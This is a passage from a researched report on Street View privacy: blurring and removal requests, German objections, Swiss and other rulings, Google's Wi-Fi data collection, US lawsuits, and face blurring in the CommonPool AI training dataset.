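Many of the people could still be recognised by their gait because the tool replaced their appearance but preserved their movements, so that the videos would remain useful for studying behaviour. Gait matters little on Street View, where panoramas are still pictures, but it matters for developers who train models on video and blur only the faces. *ReGenHuman* (2026) also criticises several existing tools for blurring or replacing faces while leaving the body unchanged.

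### Working out where a photograph was taken

Street View viewers already know where a picture was taken. A photograph on the web often has no location attached, but AI models have made it easier for a stranger to work out where it was taken. Older software compared a picture with a huge worldwide set of reference photographs, which few people had. *GeoShield* (2025) notes that general models that accept both pictures and text can now estimate a location without being trained specifically for it.

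In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested vision language models on single Street View images from around the world. Many of the models had a median error under 300 kilometres. This is impressive for one picture of a road, but a circle with a 300-kilometre radius covers nearly as much ground as Italy, so that level of accuracy would not be enough to find someone's home.

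Photographs that people post of themselves seem to be easier to locate. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on four sets of images. The models did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on pictures resembling social media posts. Developers have released much stronger models since both tests, so the models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

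A location shortens the list of candidates, though it does not identify anyone by itself. The length of that list is the main obstacle in the face-matching experiments. A man with a blurred face outside a particular house in Bragado, for example, is probably one of the few people who live there. Someone who has narrowed a photograph down to a town can also use Street View to look through its streets for the same doorway.

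### What a passer-by could have seen

Most of these identifications depend on information from outside the blurred picture, such as a neighbour's memory, ten labelled photographs or a list of 40 candidates. Someone with only the panorama sees what anybody on that pavement could have seen, such as a person in a red coat walking past a bakery. Google's Peter Fleischer made this argument in 2007, and an Argentine appeals court has since accepted a version of it.

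*Street View Images*, a note by the law firm Marval, describes the case of a man who sued over pictures of his home, workplace and vehicle. He said the pictures had led to security incidents and forced him to move house and replace the vehicle. The court rejected his claim because the pictures showed only what anyone could observe from public spaces. It also relied on an expert report's finding that Google's blurring prevents people from identifying faces, number plates and house numbers. The finding about house numbers is doubtful, since Google promises in its policy to blur only faces and plates, and the policeman's house number was reportedly visible. Hiding a plate also does not stop someone who already knows the car from recognising it.

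The comparison with a passer-by works well when a stranger views an ordinary street scene, but less well when the viewer knows the people in it. A colleague would have had to be outside the bakery at the right moment to see the person in the red coat, whereas anyone can view the panorama at any time, return to it, copy it and send it to others. Those whose recognition of a person is likely to matter, such as relatives, employers and former partners, also often have prior knowledge of that person.

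The policeman's case was even stronger, because a pedestrian of average height could not have seen over the wall. Television channels then showed the picture to people who had never been to Bragado. The appeals court cleared the telecoms company and the news site he had also sued, finding that they had helped draw attention to Google's mistake. It gave Google ten days to remove the picture, which Google had taken eight years earlier.

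## Removal requests and blurred houses

People who want Google to hide more than a face or a number plate have to ask.

### What Google asks for

A person can ask Google to blur their home, vehicle or whole body, according to Google's help page *Blur Street View Imagery*. They find the spot in Google Maps, open the Street View picture, click "Report a problem" and fill in a form. Google promises to review the request as quickly as it can but sets no deadline.

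Requests about homes have extra conditions. Only the owner or a tenant may make one, and they have to upload a document that shows the address. Google accepts a letter, a utility bill or a bank statement from the past six months, a lease of any age, and insurance or property tax records. It does not want handwritten papers or government IDs. Applicants should black out nearly everything except the address and the date, including their own name. Google deletes the document after 60 days.

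The April 2026 version of Google's *Blur Street View Imagery* required this proof only from applicants in the United States. Germans have needed it since 28 July. The Landesbeauftragte für den Datenschutz Sachsen-Anhalt explains that Google wants to keep out abusive and mistaken requests. Before the change, someone could get a house blurred against the owner's wishes, and the owner had no remedy because Google cannot undo a blur. German applicants still don't have to give a reason.

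The new rule helps an owner who wants the house visible, perhaps to sell it, and makes objecting a little harder for everyone else. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many false requests Google was getting. Google gives no figures on its help page for the requests it receives, refuses or gets wrong.

Outsiders learn about errors mostly from complaints. In its report for 2025, HmbBfDI, Hamburg's data protection authority, describes a person who appeared on Street View near their workplace. Google had blurred the face, but the person still felt easily recognisable and asked Google to hide their whole body. They complained that Google had acted late and incompletely. The authority holds that Google must offer full-body blurring and carry it out promptly. It does not give a count of such cases.

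Google calls a blur permanent, but this seems to mean only that it will never unblur that particular picture. The help page does not promise that the blur will cover earlier photographs of the same spot, which Street View users can often still open, or photographs from later drives. In Germany, at least, a request does not carry over to new pictures, so an owner who wants a house to stay hidden has to submit a new one. A house that was blurred at someone else's request may also reappear after the next drive.

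### The German objections of 2010

Google's cars began photographing Germany in 2008. In other countries, people could object once the pictures were online. *Aus den Augen, aus dem Sinn*, HmbBfDI's leaflet for residents, says that massive resistance and negotiations with the data protection authorities led Google to accept German objections before publication. Google began taking them in April 2009, according to eWeek's *Google Says 3% of German Households to Block Street View*.

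In August 2010 Google announced in *Street View kommt noch dieses Jahr nach Deutschland* (2010) that it would open Street View in Germany's 20 largest cities by the end of the year. An online tool for objections went live on 17 August. Google first set a deadline of 15 September for residents of those cities, then extended it to 15 October, giving them a little over eight weeks instead of four.

HmbBfDI's leaflet describes the online procedure:

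1. The resident marked the house on a satellite map and gave Google its address and an e-mail address.
2. Google e-mailed a link to a verification page and posted a letter with a code to the house.
3. The resident typed the code into the page, by 5 November at the latest for the 20 cities.

Google checked requests by posting a code to the address, so only someone who received post there could read it. It did not ask for a lease or a deed. Residents could also object by post, and Google sent them a form if it couldn't locate the house from their letter. Google confirmed that it had received their letters, but not that it had blurred the house. Company headquarters and public buildings did not qualify for blurring.

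Google published the number of objections on 21 October 2010 in *How many German households have opted-out of Street View?* According to the post, which Beckedahl quotes in *Zahl des Tages*, Google had received 244,237 objections out of 8,458,084 households, or 2.89%. Two-thirds of the objections came through the online tool. Some outlets, including eWeek and Silicon UK in *Street View Could Face Privacy Backlash In Germany*, swapped two digits and printed 244,327. That also works out to 2.89%, so the percentage doesn't reveal the error.

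Google hired about 200 extra people to handle the objections, or about 1,200 objections per person. According to *Street View in Germany* (Breitenbach, 2010), Philipp Schindler, the head of Google's European office, said at the launch on 18 November that the company had made more concessions in Germany than in any other country.

Some blurs were still missing. Andreas Türk, who managed Street View in Germany, had warned in October, without giving a number, that some of the houses would be visible at launch, and said that any system like this makes mistakes. Google showed a few places before the launch, in early November, and iPhone and iPad users could see houses that Google had meant to hide. Kirk's *More trouble for Street View in Germany?* (2010) reports that Google agreed to black them out after Hamburg's commissioner, Johannes Caspar, objected.

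Google also blurred too much. The Register (2010) reported that Spiegel Online had noticed Google's own Munich offices blurred along with some of the surroundings, although Google said its new manual method covered only the house, car or person and spared nearby trees and street signs. Company offices did not qualify for an objection, so perhaps somebody living in the same building had asked for the blurring.

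Blurring a house also drew attention to it. A small group of self-described transparency advocates sought out blurred houses and threw eggs at them, and some residents found handwritten notes saying that Google was "cool". Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* reports very little damage. Google blurs every face it finds but blurs a house only if somebody objects, so a blurred house, unlike a blurred face, shows that someone living there objected.

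### Indifference or effort

Google took the 2.89% figure as good news. Its spokeswoman Lena Wagner told the broadcaster Deutsche Welle that Germans were perhaps less opposed to Street View than the rhetoric suggested, and that hundreds of thousands of them used it every week to look at streets abroad (*Privacy concerns*, 2010).

In the same article, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, then a professor of internet governance at Oxford, was "staggered" that so many people had objected, given the time and effort the procedure took. He cited a 2003 Duke University study, which found that fewer than 10% of Americans ever opt out of a mailing list, and often fewer than 3%. By that standard, 2.89% is an ordinary opt-out rate and weak evidence of how many people minded. Peter Schaar, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, also thought the number was high. He took it as a sign that citizens wanted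 to decide for themselves which data about them goes online, according to AP's *Google* (2010).

A survey from earlier that year supports the second reading. It found that over half of Germans opposed having their homes shown. If this held for the 20 cities, only about one in 17 opposed households filed an objection. But opposing something in a survey takes little effort, and many of those people may have had only a mild preference.

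Lack of awareness probably explains less here than it would for most opt-outs, because ministers attacked Google in public and the company bought advertisements in major magazines and newspapers to explain the service. People who knew about the service could still have missed the deadline or not known where to write. About 80,000 of the objections came in outside the online tool, so a web-only procedure would probably have lost many of them.

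The percentage is also a share of households, whereas a map user sees buildings. Suppose 1,000 households live in 100 blocks of ten flats, and 29 households object. If each lives in a different block and Google blurs the whole front, map users cannot see 29 of the 100 blocks. This may be why 9to5Google (2023) later described the German pictures as "mostly blurred out", though that is an exaggeration even on these assumptions. Beckedahl complained that Google had kept quiet about objections from outside the 20 cities, where he expected the owners of detached houses to be more eager to object.

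Better evidence could separate the two readings. A survey of households in the 20 cities could have asked whether they knew about the objection, whether they wanted their home on the map and, if not, why they had done nothing. Google should also have been able to count the people who marked a house on the satellite map but never entered the code. Those people knew they could object and wanted to, so their number would show how many the effort alone deterred. The best test would be to send a random group of households a prepaid card with a box to tick. Indifference would be the better explanation if about 3% returned it, whereas a 30% return would suggest that the 2010 figure mostly reflected the procedure rather than what people wanted.

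### New pictures in 2023

The 2010 pictures stayed online for 13 years without an update, so Street View did not show Hamburg's Elbphilharmonie concert hall, which opened in the meantime. In March 2023, Google approached the Hamburg authority to discuss terms for publishing new pictures (Daily Maverick, 2023). The authority says it agreed clear rules with the company at an early stage, including people's right to object to their house being shown (HmbBfDI, 2024, press release).

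Under *Vorabwidersprüche bei StreetView und vergleichbaren Diensten* (2020), a decision by the Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, a company may be able to publish street views without consent on the basis of its legitimate interests. It must inform the public before it starts filming and make faces and number plates unrecognisable. It must accept requests online and by post, including those about house fronts and private land beside the street, and take account of them from the moment of capture at the latest. Swiss rules similarly require a free and simple procedure for requests.

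The old objections did not carry over to the new pictures. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer organisation, advised in *Keine Fotos bei Google Street View und Apple Look Around* (2024) that people who had objected before would have to do so again. There are arguments for starting afresh, since many tenants of 2010 had moved, their successors might prefer a visible house, and a list of objectors that Google kept for 13 years would itself be personal data. But owners who still lived in the same house had stated their wish plainly and had good reason to believe the matter was settled. Google could perhaps have written to the addresses on its list, if it still had one.

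Plattform Privatheit's *Google Street View* (2024) cites figures from the Hamburg authority showing that Google had received only about 100,000 objections to the new pictures by March 2024. Objecting had become easier, since an e-mail with the address was enough and people no longer had to wait for a code by post. The number should have risen if effort alone had held people back in 2010, but the controversy had also died down, so fewer people would have known about the new pictures. The figure can't be converted to a percentage for comparison with 2.89%, because it comes without a count of the households whose homes Google had published by then.

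Alexander Roßnagel, the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, listed several explanations in the same interview. Many people don't notice Street View, don't see the risks, don't know how to object or never get round to it. He added that deliberately not objecting is also an exercise of the right to control one's data. He did not estimate how many people fell into each group. Google's survey, in which 91% of respondents rated Street View positively, does not help much either, because people can like the service and still want their own house left out.

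### What a request depends on

Requests about houses were easier to handle than requests about people. Under the 2010 procedure, Germans could also object in advance to pictures of themselves or their cars, beyond the automatic blurring. Google offered no online tool for this, so people had to write a letter saying where and, if possible, when the camera car had passed. They also had to describe themselves in detail, for example their striking clothes, a pram or a dog on a lead. Google expected to find the picture only in isolated cases, and it refused to tell people when it had not found it.

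Google held all the pictures and accepted objections from both residents and pedestrians. Residents could assume that the cars had photographed their house, because Google had covered practically the whole country, and their address was enough to find the picture. Pedestrians, however, had to have noticed the car. The model letter that Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg offered in 2024 still has blanks for the date, the street, the approximate time and the writer's clothing.

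Publication makes a picture easier to find, because people can look up the places they visit and click on themselves. They can't do this with recordings that a company never publishes. HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2023* (2024) describes the rules that German regulators set for carmakers whose test vehicles film streets to train driving software. The vehicles should carry visible pictograms and a website address so that people can learn who is filming them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, however, a company that can show it is unable to identify a person need not answer that person's requests for access or deletion unless they supply details that make identification possible, such as the exact place and time. The regulators want carmakers to tell people which details to supply. Most people in a web-scraped AI dataset would have no such details to give.

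A person who finds the picture still needs someone who can change it everywhere. Google could blur a house in its own pictures, but it had no control over other photographers. In the comments under Beckedahl's article, readers planned to photograph the blurred houses themselves and upload the pictures to Picasa and Panoramio, two photo services that Google owned. One commenter replied that people like these had finally persuaded him or her to object. By 2024 Apple was also photographing Hamburg for Look Around, its equivalent of Street View. Residents who wanted their house hidden there had to e-mail Apple separately, because it provided neither a form nor a postal address.

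## Suspensions, bans and court conditions

From 2009 onwards, several regulators and courts set terms for Street View across a whole country, while a blurring request affects only one house or person. Switzerland has the fullest record, because its data protection commissioner sued Google over the quality of the blurring. Two courts then disagreed on whether Google could publish pictures in which its software had missed a face.

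### The Swiss commissioner's demands

Google opened Street View in Switzerland on 18 August 2009 with more than 20 million pictures. Within four weeks, Hanspeter Thür, the Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner, had sent the company a formal recommendation, EDÖB's *Empfehlung* (2009). (His office is known as EDÖB in German and FDPIC in English.)

Google had told Thür that its software blurred about 98% of faces and number plates. He had not checked this figure, but thought that even 98% was too low. By his estimate the pictures showed well over a million people and cars, so tens of thousands would still be recognisable. The cameras also stood about 2.75 metres above the road and looked over hedges and fences, which are usually a little over two metres high. He added in FDPIC's *Street View* (2009) that blurring a face was not enough to conceal someone in an outlying district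 with few people about, because users could zoom in on them.

Google offered to retrain its software on Swiss plates and to use a new version of its face detector in Switzerland first. It said that no software would catch everything, and it refused to check the pictures by hand because it considered the effort disproportionate. Thür did not accept removal requests as a substitute, because people would have to look for violations of their own rights without knowing when or where a car had photographed them, and some had no internet connection.

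He asked Google to do five things:

- blur every face and plate completely
- make people anonymous near places such as women's shelters, hospitals, schools, prisons and courts
- keep enclosed yards and gardens out of the pictures, and lower the cameras
- remove pictures taken from private roads without consent
- announce a week ahead which towns it would photograph, and which it would put online

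Google rejected most of this in October 2009, and Thür sued in November. A month later the two sides agreed on terms that would apply until the case ended, set out in the FDPIC's *Agreement concerning Google Street View* (2009). Google would add no new Swiss pictures until there was a final ruling, which it would obey. Its cars could keep driving at the company's own risk. The agreement covered only further pictures, so the ones Thür had complained about could stay online while the courts considered them.

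### The 2011 ruling for complete blurring

The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) granted nearly all of Thür's demands in its *Urteil vom 30. März 2011* (2011). It required Google to make all faces and number plates unrecognisable before publication, by hand if the software failed. It dismissed only the demand about private roads, where it considered ordinary blurring enough unless the pictures showed private areas.

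Google had argued that passers-by were incidental to pictures of streets. The judges replied that whether a place is public depends on who is looking. They said a residential street is public to someone walking through it but part of private life for its residents, and a customer entering a city-centre pharmacy may also consider the visit private. They also thought the zoom function could make a background figure the subject of the picture.

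Google also argued that few people minded, since it was receiving almost no removal requests. The court found the lack of requests unsurprising because Google had put no new Swiss pictures online since December 2009.

Google also relied on a rule that people who make their own data public usually cannot object when others use it. According to the judges, people do not make their data public merely by putting up with a camera car. Many don't notice the car, and those who do have no duty to get out of its way and often no time to.

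The judges gave little weight to the cost of checking pictures by hand. They reasoned that the expense would not threaten Google's survival and that Google could charge users, since nothing required Street View to be free. Both sides had asked for an expert report on what manual checks would cost, but the court refused because the answer could not change the outcome.

A rough estimate suggests that checking the pictures by hand was manageable. Looking at 20 million pictures for five seconds each would take about 28,000 hours, or around 15 people working full-time for a year. Blurring the missed faces would take more time. Google's Peter Fleischer called manual blurring financially and logistically unfeasible, according to eWeek's *Google Street View Infringes on Privacy, Say Swiss*, but Google may have worried more about other countries making the same demand. Google appealed and threatened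 to remove all its pictures of Switzerland.

### The Supreme Court's reasoning

On appeal, Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court accepted most of the lower court's legal analysis but overturned the requirement for complete blurring (Bundesgericht, *Urteil vom 31. Mai 2012*).

Google had argued that the commissioner had no authority over pictures it published from the United States. The judges disagreed, because Google took the pictures in Switzerland, the pictures showed Swiss people and streets, and people in Switzerland could view them. Sending the hard disks to Belgium for processing did not change their conclusion.

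The Swiss court considered whether the pictures were personal data. Under Swiss law, as under the European rules, a picture is personal data if somebody could work out who the person in it is with a realistic amount of effort. Swiss law also considers how interested anyone would be in finding out. When a company passes information on, it is enough that the recipient can identify the person. Google publishes Street View to everyone, so a picture can be personal data if a neighbour could recognise the person in it, even if nobody at Google could.

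By this test the raw, unblurred pictures are personal data, and so are published pictures in which someone can still recognise a person. The court thought recognition fairly likely near people's homes, where the place, the situation, and a person's clothing and posture can identify them despite a blurred face. Number plates, houses, gardens and yards are also personal data, because outsiders can easily link them to a person. The judges did not decide whether a plain house front with no view inside is personal data, since Thür, unlike German officials, had not asked for whole buildings to be hidden.

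The court also held that taking a picture can by itself infringe a person's rights, and that publishing a picture that singles someone out without their consent always does, even if the photographer was entitled to take it. Google had compared its cameras to the eyes of a passer-by, but the judges said that glimpsing someone in a garden differs from photographing them and putting the picture online permanently.

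The Swiss Federal Supreme Court recognised that collecting images could itself do harm, but nearly all the duties it imposed on Google concern publication. The lower court had barred Google from photographing enclosed gardens at all, whereas the Supreme Court barred it only from publishing such pictures.

The Supreme Court reversed the main order because it weighed the interests differently. The administrative court had weighed the privacy of the people photographed against Google's wish to save money. The Supreme Court also considered the interests of users, who plan journeys, look for homes and explore unfamiliar places with Street View. It thought many of the infringements were minor, as the pictures usually show a still moment from some time ago and often reveal little about the person. Google could correct most of them quickly if people asked. The court considered total protection against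 unauthorised pictures no longer possible in a society where so many circulate.

### The Swiss conditions

The court therefore tolerated an error rate of about 1%, on conditions:

1. **Software.** Google must aim for complete blurring with all available technical means and keep its software up to date.
2. **Requests.** It must fix missed faces and plates by hand when people ask, quickly, free of charge and without requiring a reason. The judges found the existing "report a problem" button too small and wanted a clearly visible link. Google must also accept letters at a Swiss address and advertise the right to object at least every three years.
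3. **Sensitive places.** Near schools, hospitals, retirement homes, women's shelters, courts and prisons, it must hide skin colour, clothing and disability aids as well as faces, and do so before publication.
4. **Private areas.** It may not publish views into enclosed gardens and yards that a passer-by could not see and that it took from above two metres, unless the people concerned consent. It had up to three years to remove older pictures of this kind.
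5. **Notice.** It must announce its drives, and the publication of new pictures, at least a week ahead. The law firm Walder Wyss notes in *Swiss Federal Supreme Court Lowers Requirements on Google Street View* (2012) that this means both online and in the local press.

The rule on sensitive places is the strictest because, as the court had noted, people can still recognize someone they know when the face is blurred. A woman entering a shelter, for example, may fear a former partner who knows her coat and build. If hiding people one by one proved too difficult, the judges said, Google could blur the building and everyone outside it. It would have to avoid showing why it had blurred the place or who had asked. Revealing this could lead to harassment, as in Germany, where people threw eggs at houses after their owners objected to Street View.

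Google argued that tram passengers and upstairs neighbours could see as much of a garden as its cameras could. The court answered that still pictures, which viewers can enlarge, give many more people a much closer look. It chose a camera height of two metres because that roughly matches the eye level of someone on the pavement, which is usually a little higher than the road. The policeman in Bragado stood behind a two-metre wall, so a similar rule in Argentina would probably have kept him off Street View without software having to recognise him.

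Requests are less simple than the judges may have intended. According to datenrecht.ch, the commissioner advises people to check the neighbouring pictures too and report each one separately, because the cars take pictures in series.

Both sides were pleased with the ruling. Google's head of legal affairs in Switzerland said the court had upheld the essential point of the appeal, while Thür was "extremely satisfied" (Swissinfo, *Court rules in favour of Google Street View*). Thür lost on complete blurring but won on gardens, sensitive places, public notice and his authority over foreign companies.

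### How much the 1% allows

The commissioner's office told the court that there were 20 million Swiss pictures. The judges calculated that an error rate of 2% would leave 400,000 of them inadequately blurred, and that even 0.5% would leave 100,000. They went on to accept a rate of 1% without giving the corresponding figure, which is 200,000.

It is not entirely clear what the percentage refers to. The court multiplied it by the number of pictures, and its headnote, which datenrecht.ch gives in English, also speaks of 1% of images. But the 98% that Google gave Thür in 2009 was a share of faces and plates. The administrative court's range of 0.9% to 2.5%, which the Supreme Court used, may have been of the same kind. The number of permitted errors depends heavily on the reading:

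| What the 1% applies to | Total in 2009 | Permitted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | More than 20 million | At least 200,000 |
| Faces and plates | Well over 1 million, by Thür's estimate | Somewhat over 10,000 |

A limit per picture allows about 20 times as many errors here as a limit per face. Judging by its engineers' test, Google's 2009 system could have met a 1% limit per picture, at least for faces, but would have failed badly under a 1% limit per face.

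The court didn't specify who should measure the rate or on which pictures. It relied on Thür's power to demand progress data from Google and issue new recommendations, and on the threat of private lawsuits. The 1% was thus a reason for not ordering manual checks rather than a standard anyone would routinely test.

A percentage also doesn't limit the number of people exposed if the collection grows. Google expanded its Swiss coverage in May 2015, adding ten times more images, according to Swissinfo's *Google beefs up restricted Swiss Street View*. Adding that many to the original 20 million would raise the permitted errors from 200,000 to over 2 million. The camera rule still left some gaps, but Swiss users otherwise got much more Street View coverage after the ruling than before.

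### What the cars recorded besides pictures

While the Swiss case was under way, Google admitted that its cars had been recording data from home Wi-Fi networks along the road. Each router broadcasts the network's name and a hardware number that is normally unique to the device. A company that knows where each router is can work out a phone's location from the networks the phone detects, even where satellite positioning works badly.

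A car could collect these identifiers without recording what people were doing online, but Google's equipment also stored payload data, the content of messages, from networks that had no password. Each car passed a house in seconds and its receiver switched channels about five times a second, so it caught only fragments. The French authority, the CNIL, still found passwords and extracts from e-mails in the data it inspected. Google put the total at about 600 gigabytes, from more than 30 countries.

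In April 2010, German regulators asked what the Street View cars were recording. Google replied publicly that they collected Wi-Fi network names and hardware numbers but no payload data. Hamburg's data protection authority then asked to examine the data. Google checked, found that its statement had been wrong, and on 14 May admitted this and stopped the cars. It blamed experimental code, written by an engineer in 2006, that it said had gone into the Street View software by mistake.

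That explanation looked less convincing after an uncensored version of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigation report came out in 2012. According to the campaign group EPIC's *Swiss Court Sets Out Requirements for Google Street View in Switzerland* (2012), the report revealed that Google had intercepted the data intentionally and for business purposes. The engineer had told colleagues about the payload collection, though managers said they had not known. Either way, Google had a large privacy team and still let its cars record private messages for about three years.

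Several authorities found the collection unlawful. EPIC's *Swiss Court Finds Google Street View Violates Privacy Rights* (2011) names those of the United Kingdom, France and Spain, and Thür reached the same conclusion for Switzerland in FDPIC's *18th Report on Activities*. The penalties were small:

| Authority | Year | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CNIL, France | 2011 | €100,000 |
| FCC, United States | 2012 | $25,000, for obstructing its inquiry |
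| 38 US states, joint settlement | 2013 | $7 million |
| Hamburg data protection authority | 2013 | €145,000 |

The largest of these was little more than an hour of Google's revenue at the time. Hamburg's fine was close to the maximum the law then allowed for a negligent breach.

Blurring could not protect anyone against the Wi-Fi recording, because it hides part of a picture before publication, and Google never published the Wi-Fi data. Removal requests did not help either, because people could not look up their intercepted e-mails as they could find their houses on Street View. The advance notices about the cars did not mention the recording. Only a password on the network, which many households lacked, or a decision by Google not to record the data could protect people.

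A regulator exposed the practice by asking to see the raw material, after Google had given an incorrect account of it. People whose data is in an unpublished training corpus likewise depend on the developer's description unless somebody can inspect the corpus.

### Suspensions in other countries

Swissinfo lists several other governments and regulators that intervened. Greece's data protection authority stopped Google from taking or publishing pictures while it sought answers to legal questions, including how long Google would store the pictures and how it would warn people. The Wi-Fi affair made regulators elsewhere more suspicious. The table compares six countries, including Japan, where Google changed its cameras without a ban, and India, where the main objection was security.

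| Country | Objection | Measure | What changed | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | Storage of pictures and notice to the public | Ban on taking and publishing pictures, 2009 | No known change to the pictures | Opened June 2014 |
| Austria | Wi-Fi collection and unanswered questions | Suspension, 2010 | Google promised blurring before publication and information about the right to object | Cleared April 2011, opened July 2018 |
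| Czech Republic | Cameras that could see over fences | Suspension of new photography, 2010 | Google reportedly agreed to lower its cameras | Approved 2011, near-national coverage June 2012 |
| Germany | Pictures of homes | Objections before publication, 2010 | Google blurred the houses of those who objected and stopped adding cities | New pictures July 2023 |
| Japan | Views into gardens and yards | None, after public protests | Google lowered its cameras and photographed streets again, from 2009 | Never left |
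| India | Security | Police stopped the cars in 2011, and the government refused permission in 2016 | Indian companies take the pictures | July 2022 |

The length of Street View's absence from a country is a poor guide to how strict the regulator was. Austria is the clearest case. Its authority registered Street View in April 2011, and PogoWasRight's *Authorities in Austria and Switzerland Rule on Google Street View* describes the conditions. Google had to blur faces and plates before publication and tell people they could object to certain images. It already blurred pictures and accepted objections elsewhere, so the conditions can hardly have been a serious obstacle. Yet Google did not open the service in Austria for another seven years. Germany didn't ban Street View, and the long wait for new pictures there was Google's choice, probably because the objections had made them expensive and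 unpopular.

The Greek ban and the Austrian suspension therefore seem to have delayed Street View without changing it much. Greek residents had a few more years without pictures of their streets, which was some benefit to people who didn't want to appear. But when the service arrived, they had essentially the same protection as residents of countries that had never objected.

The changes to camera height lasted longer. A lower camera protects everyone behind a fence or hedge, including people who have never heard of Street View, and nobody has to fill in a form. Unlike a face detector, it has no error rate. It also has drawbacks for the company, since walls and parked cars block more of the view and old pictures may need replacing. In Japan, public protest alone led Google to lower its cameras. In Switzerland, the court's rule was still in force when Google expanded the service in 2015, and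 Swissinfo attributed the remaining gaps to that rule.

Advance objections in Germany and stricter blurring near sensitive places in Switzerland also changed the published pictures. The objections protected only people who applied. The Swiss blurring requires no application, but it covers only certain places and depends on Google identifying them correctly.

India's security agencies worried that detailed street pictures could help people plan attacks. When Street View returned in 2022, Google worked with two Indian companies, Genesys International and Tech Mahindra, because the government by then reserved this kind of mapping for domestic firms. This gave India more control over who took the pictures but did little to protect the people in them.

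Rules on public notice changed how Google collected images more than they changed Street View itself. Italy ordered Google to announce its drives three days ahead, and Switzerland required a week's notice. An announcement in a local newspaper at least reaches people who would never visit Google's website.

Neither Switzerland nor any of these six countries made Google ask passers-by for permission or permanently capped the number of pictures. Google had to photograph less for a time, or from lower down. But once it met a regulator's conditions, it could generally extend the service across the country, which supports the view that blurring made mass collection acceptable. The best evidence against that view is that regulators and residents got Google to lower its cameras, which it had not offered to do at the start.

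### Lawsuits in the United States

Americans who objected to the pictures had less success. The leading case is *Boring v. Google*, which Aaron and Christine Boring brought in Pennsylvania in 2008. They lived near Pittsburgh at the end of a private road that they said had a "no trespassing" sign. A Street View car had driven up the road and photographed their house and swimming pool. They sued for invasion of privacy and trespass, among other claims.

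A federal district court dismissed the whole case in 2009. In January 2010 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the privacy claim. Pennsylvania law required an intrusion that would be highly offensive to a person of ordinary sensibilities, and the judges did not think that driving up an ungated driveway and photographing the view met that test. They revived the trespass claim because entering someone's land without permission is unlawful even if it does no damage. Later that year Google accepted a judgment against it and paid the couple one dollar.

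The Swiss courts treated publishing a recognisable picture without consent as an infringement that Google had to justify, whereas the Borings had to show that the picture was offensive enough to count as an infringement. Thür sued on behalf of everyone in Switzerland and could rely on a collection of badly blurred pictures without proving that any particular person had suffered. The Borings could complain only about their own house, so even a complete victory would have left the rest of Street View unchanged.

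The contrast is weaker for private roads. Thür's demand that Google remove all pictures taken from private roads without consent also failed, and the American couple at least established that Google's car should not have been on theirs. The couple might still have done better in Switzerland, where Google may not publish pictures of a garden taken from a height of more than two metres if passers-by couldn't see it.

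American plaintiffs had more success with claims over the Wi-Fi data, because federal wiretap law prohibits intercepting private communications whether or not the interception is offensive. Google argued that signals from networks without passwords were open to the public, like a radio broadcast. In *Joffe v. Google* (2013), a federal appeals court rejected this argument and let the case proceed. Google later settled for $13 million. Most of the money went to privacy organisations rather than the people whose data Google had recorded, because identifying those people would have meant searching the intercepted messages.

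## Face blurring in image datasets used to train AI

The curators of CommonPool, the dataset of 12.8 billion web images and captions, protect faces with the same basic technique as Google but apply it at a different point. Google blurs a panorama before anyone outside the company can view it, whereas a CommonPool user runs a script that downloads the clear pictures and blurs the faces on the user's own computer. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) describes this setup. The curators built the dataset for a research competition, also called DataComp, in which every team uses the same training code and competes by choosing which pictures to train on.

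### How CommonPool blurs faces

The curators ran SCRFD, a freely available face detector, over the images. For each face it found, they recorded the coordinates of a rectangle around it in the published table, beside the image's web address and caption. The download script blurs the area inside each rectangle and blends the edges into the rest of the picture.

To save computing, the curators shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels before running the face detector, SCRFD, but the script saves pictures at up to 512 pixels on the longer side. A face 20 pixels wide in a saved 512-pixel picture was therefore only about 9 pixels wide during detection, so SCRFD could miss faces that are still fairly distinct in the user's copy.

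SCRFD also gives each candidate face a score, and the curators kept those that scored above 0.3, the default its developers use for drawing boxes on pictures. A lower threshold would have caught more faces but produced more false alarms. False alarms matter less in a training corpus than in Street View, because hardly anyone looks at the corpus's pictures. Gadre and colleagues wrote that recall mattered more to them than precision, since a few extra boxes don't harm anyone's privacy, but they judged that 0.3 worked well enough.

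Users can turn the blurring off by changing a setting. The curators have no obvious way of knowing who has done so, because the script runs on users' own machines.

Hong and colleagues point out that anyone can use the box coordinates meant for blurring to find the faces instead. In their sample of 100,000 images, SCRFD had marked at least one face in about 25,000, which suggests that about 3.2 billion rows of the full table carry a box. Even after subtracting false alarms, the table lists more than 2 billion pictures of people, with the position of each face. Without the boxes, someone collecting faces to train recognition software would have to search all 12.8 billion images. A blurred patch on Street View also shows where a face was, but Google does not publish the unblurred image, whereas CommonPool gives its web address.

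The curators could have left out the boxes and asked each user to run a detector, but that would have required more computing from users, and many would probably have skipped that step. The curators could also have distributed blurred pictures instead of web addresses. This would have kept the clear versions out of the dataset, but it would have meant storing and republishing billions of photographs belonging to other people.

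### The curators' test

Gadre and colleagues checked SCRFD by hand on 3,293 random CommonPool images and compared it with Rekognition, Amazon's commercial service. They scored images rather than individual faces, counting an image as a success only if the detector found every clearly visible face in it. Cartoons of invented people did not count as faces. SCRFD's recall was 90.53% and its precision 75.87%. They also published the share of all images that each detector handled correctly, so the number of images behind these percentages can be calculated.

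| | SCRFD | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|
| Images with clearly visible faces | 528 | 528 |
| Images in which it found all of them | 478 | 495 |
| Images in which it missed at least one | 50 | 33 |
| Images it wrongly marked | 152 | 80 |
| Recall | 90.53% | 93.75% |
| Precision | 75.87% | 86.09% |

SCRFD missed a visible face in 50 of the 3,293 images, or 1.5%. At that rate, about 194 million of CommonPool's 12.8 billion images would contain a clear face that the script does not blur. Since the estimate rests on only 50 misses, the true number could plausibly be between 140 and 250 million. Rekognition would have cut the misses by a third. Hong and colleagues think the curators probably chose SCRFD because it was fast and free.

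### The 2025 audit

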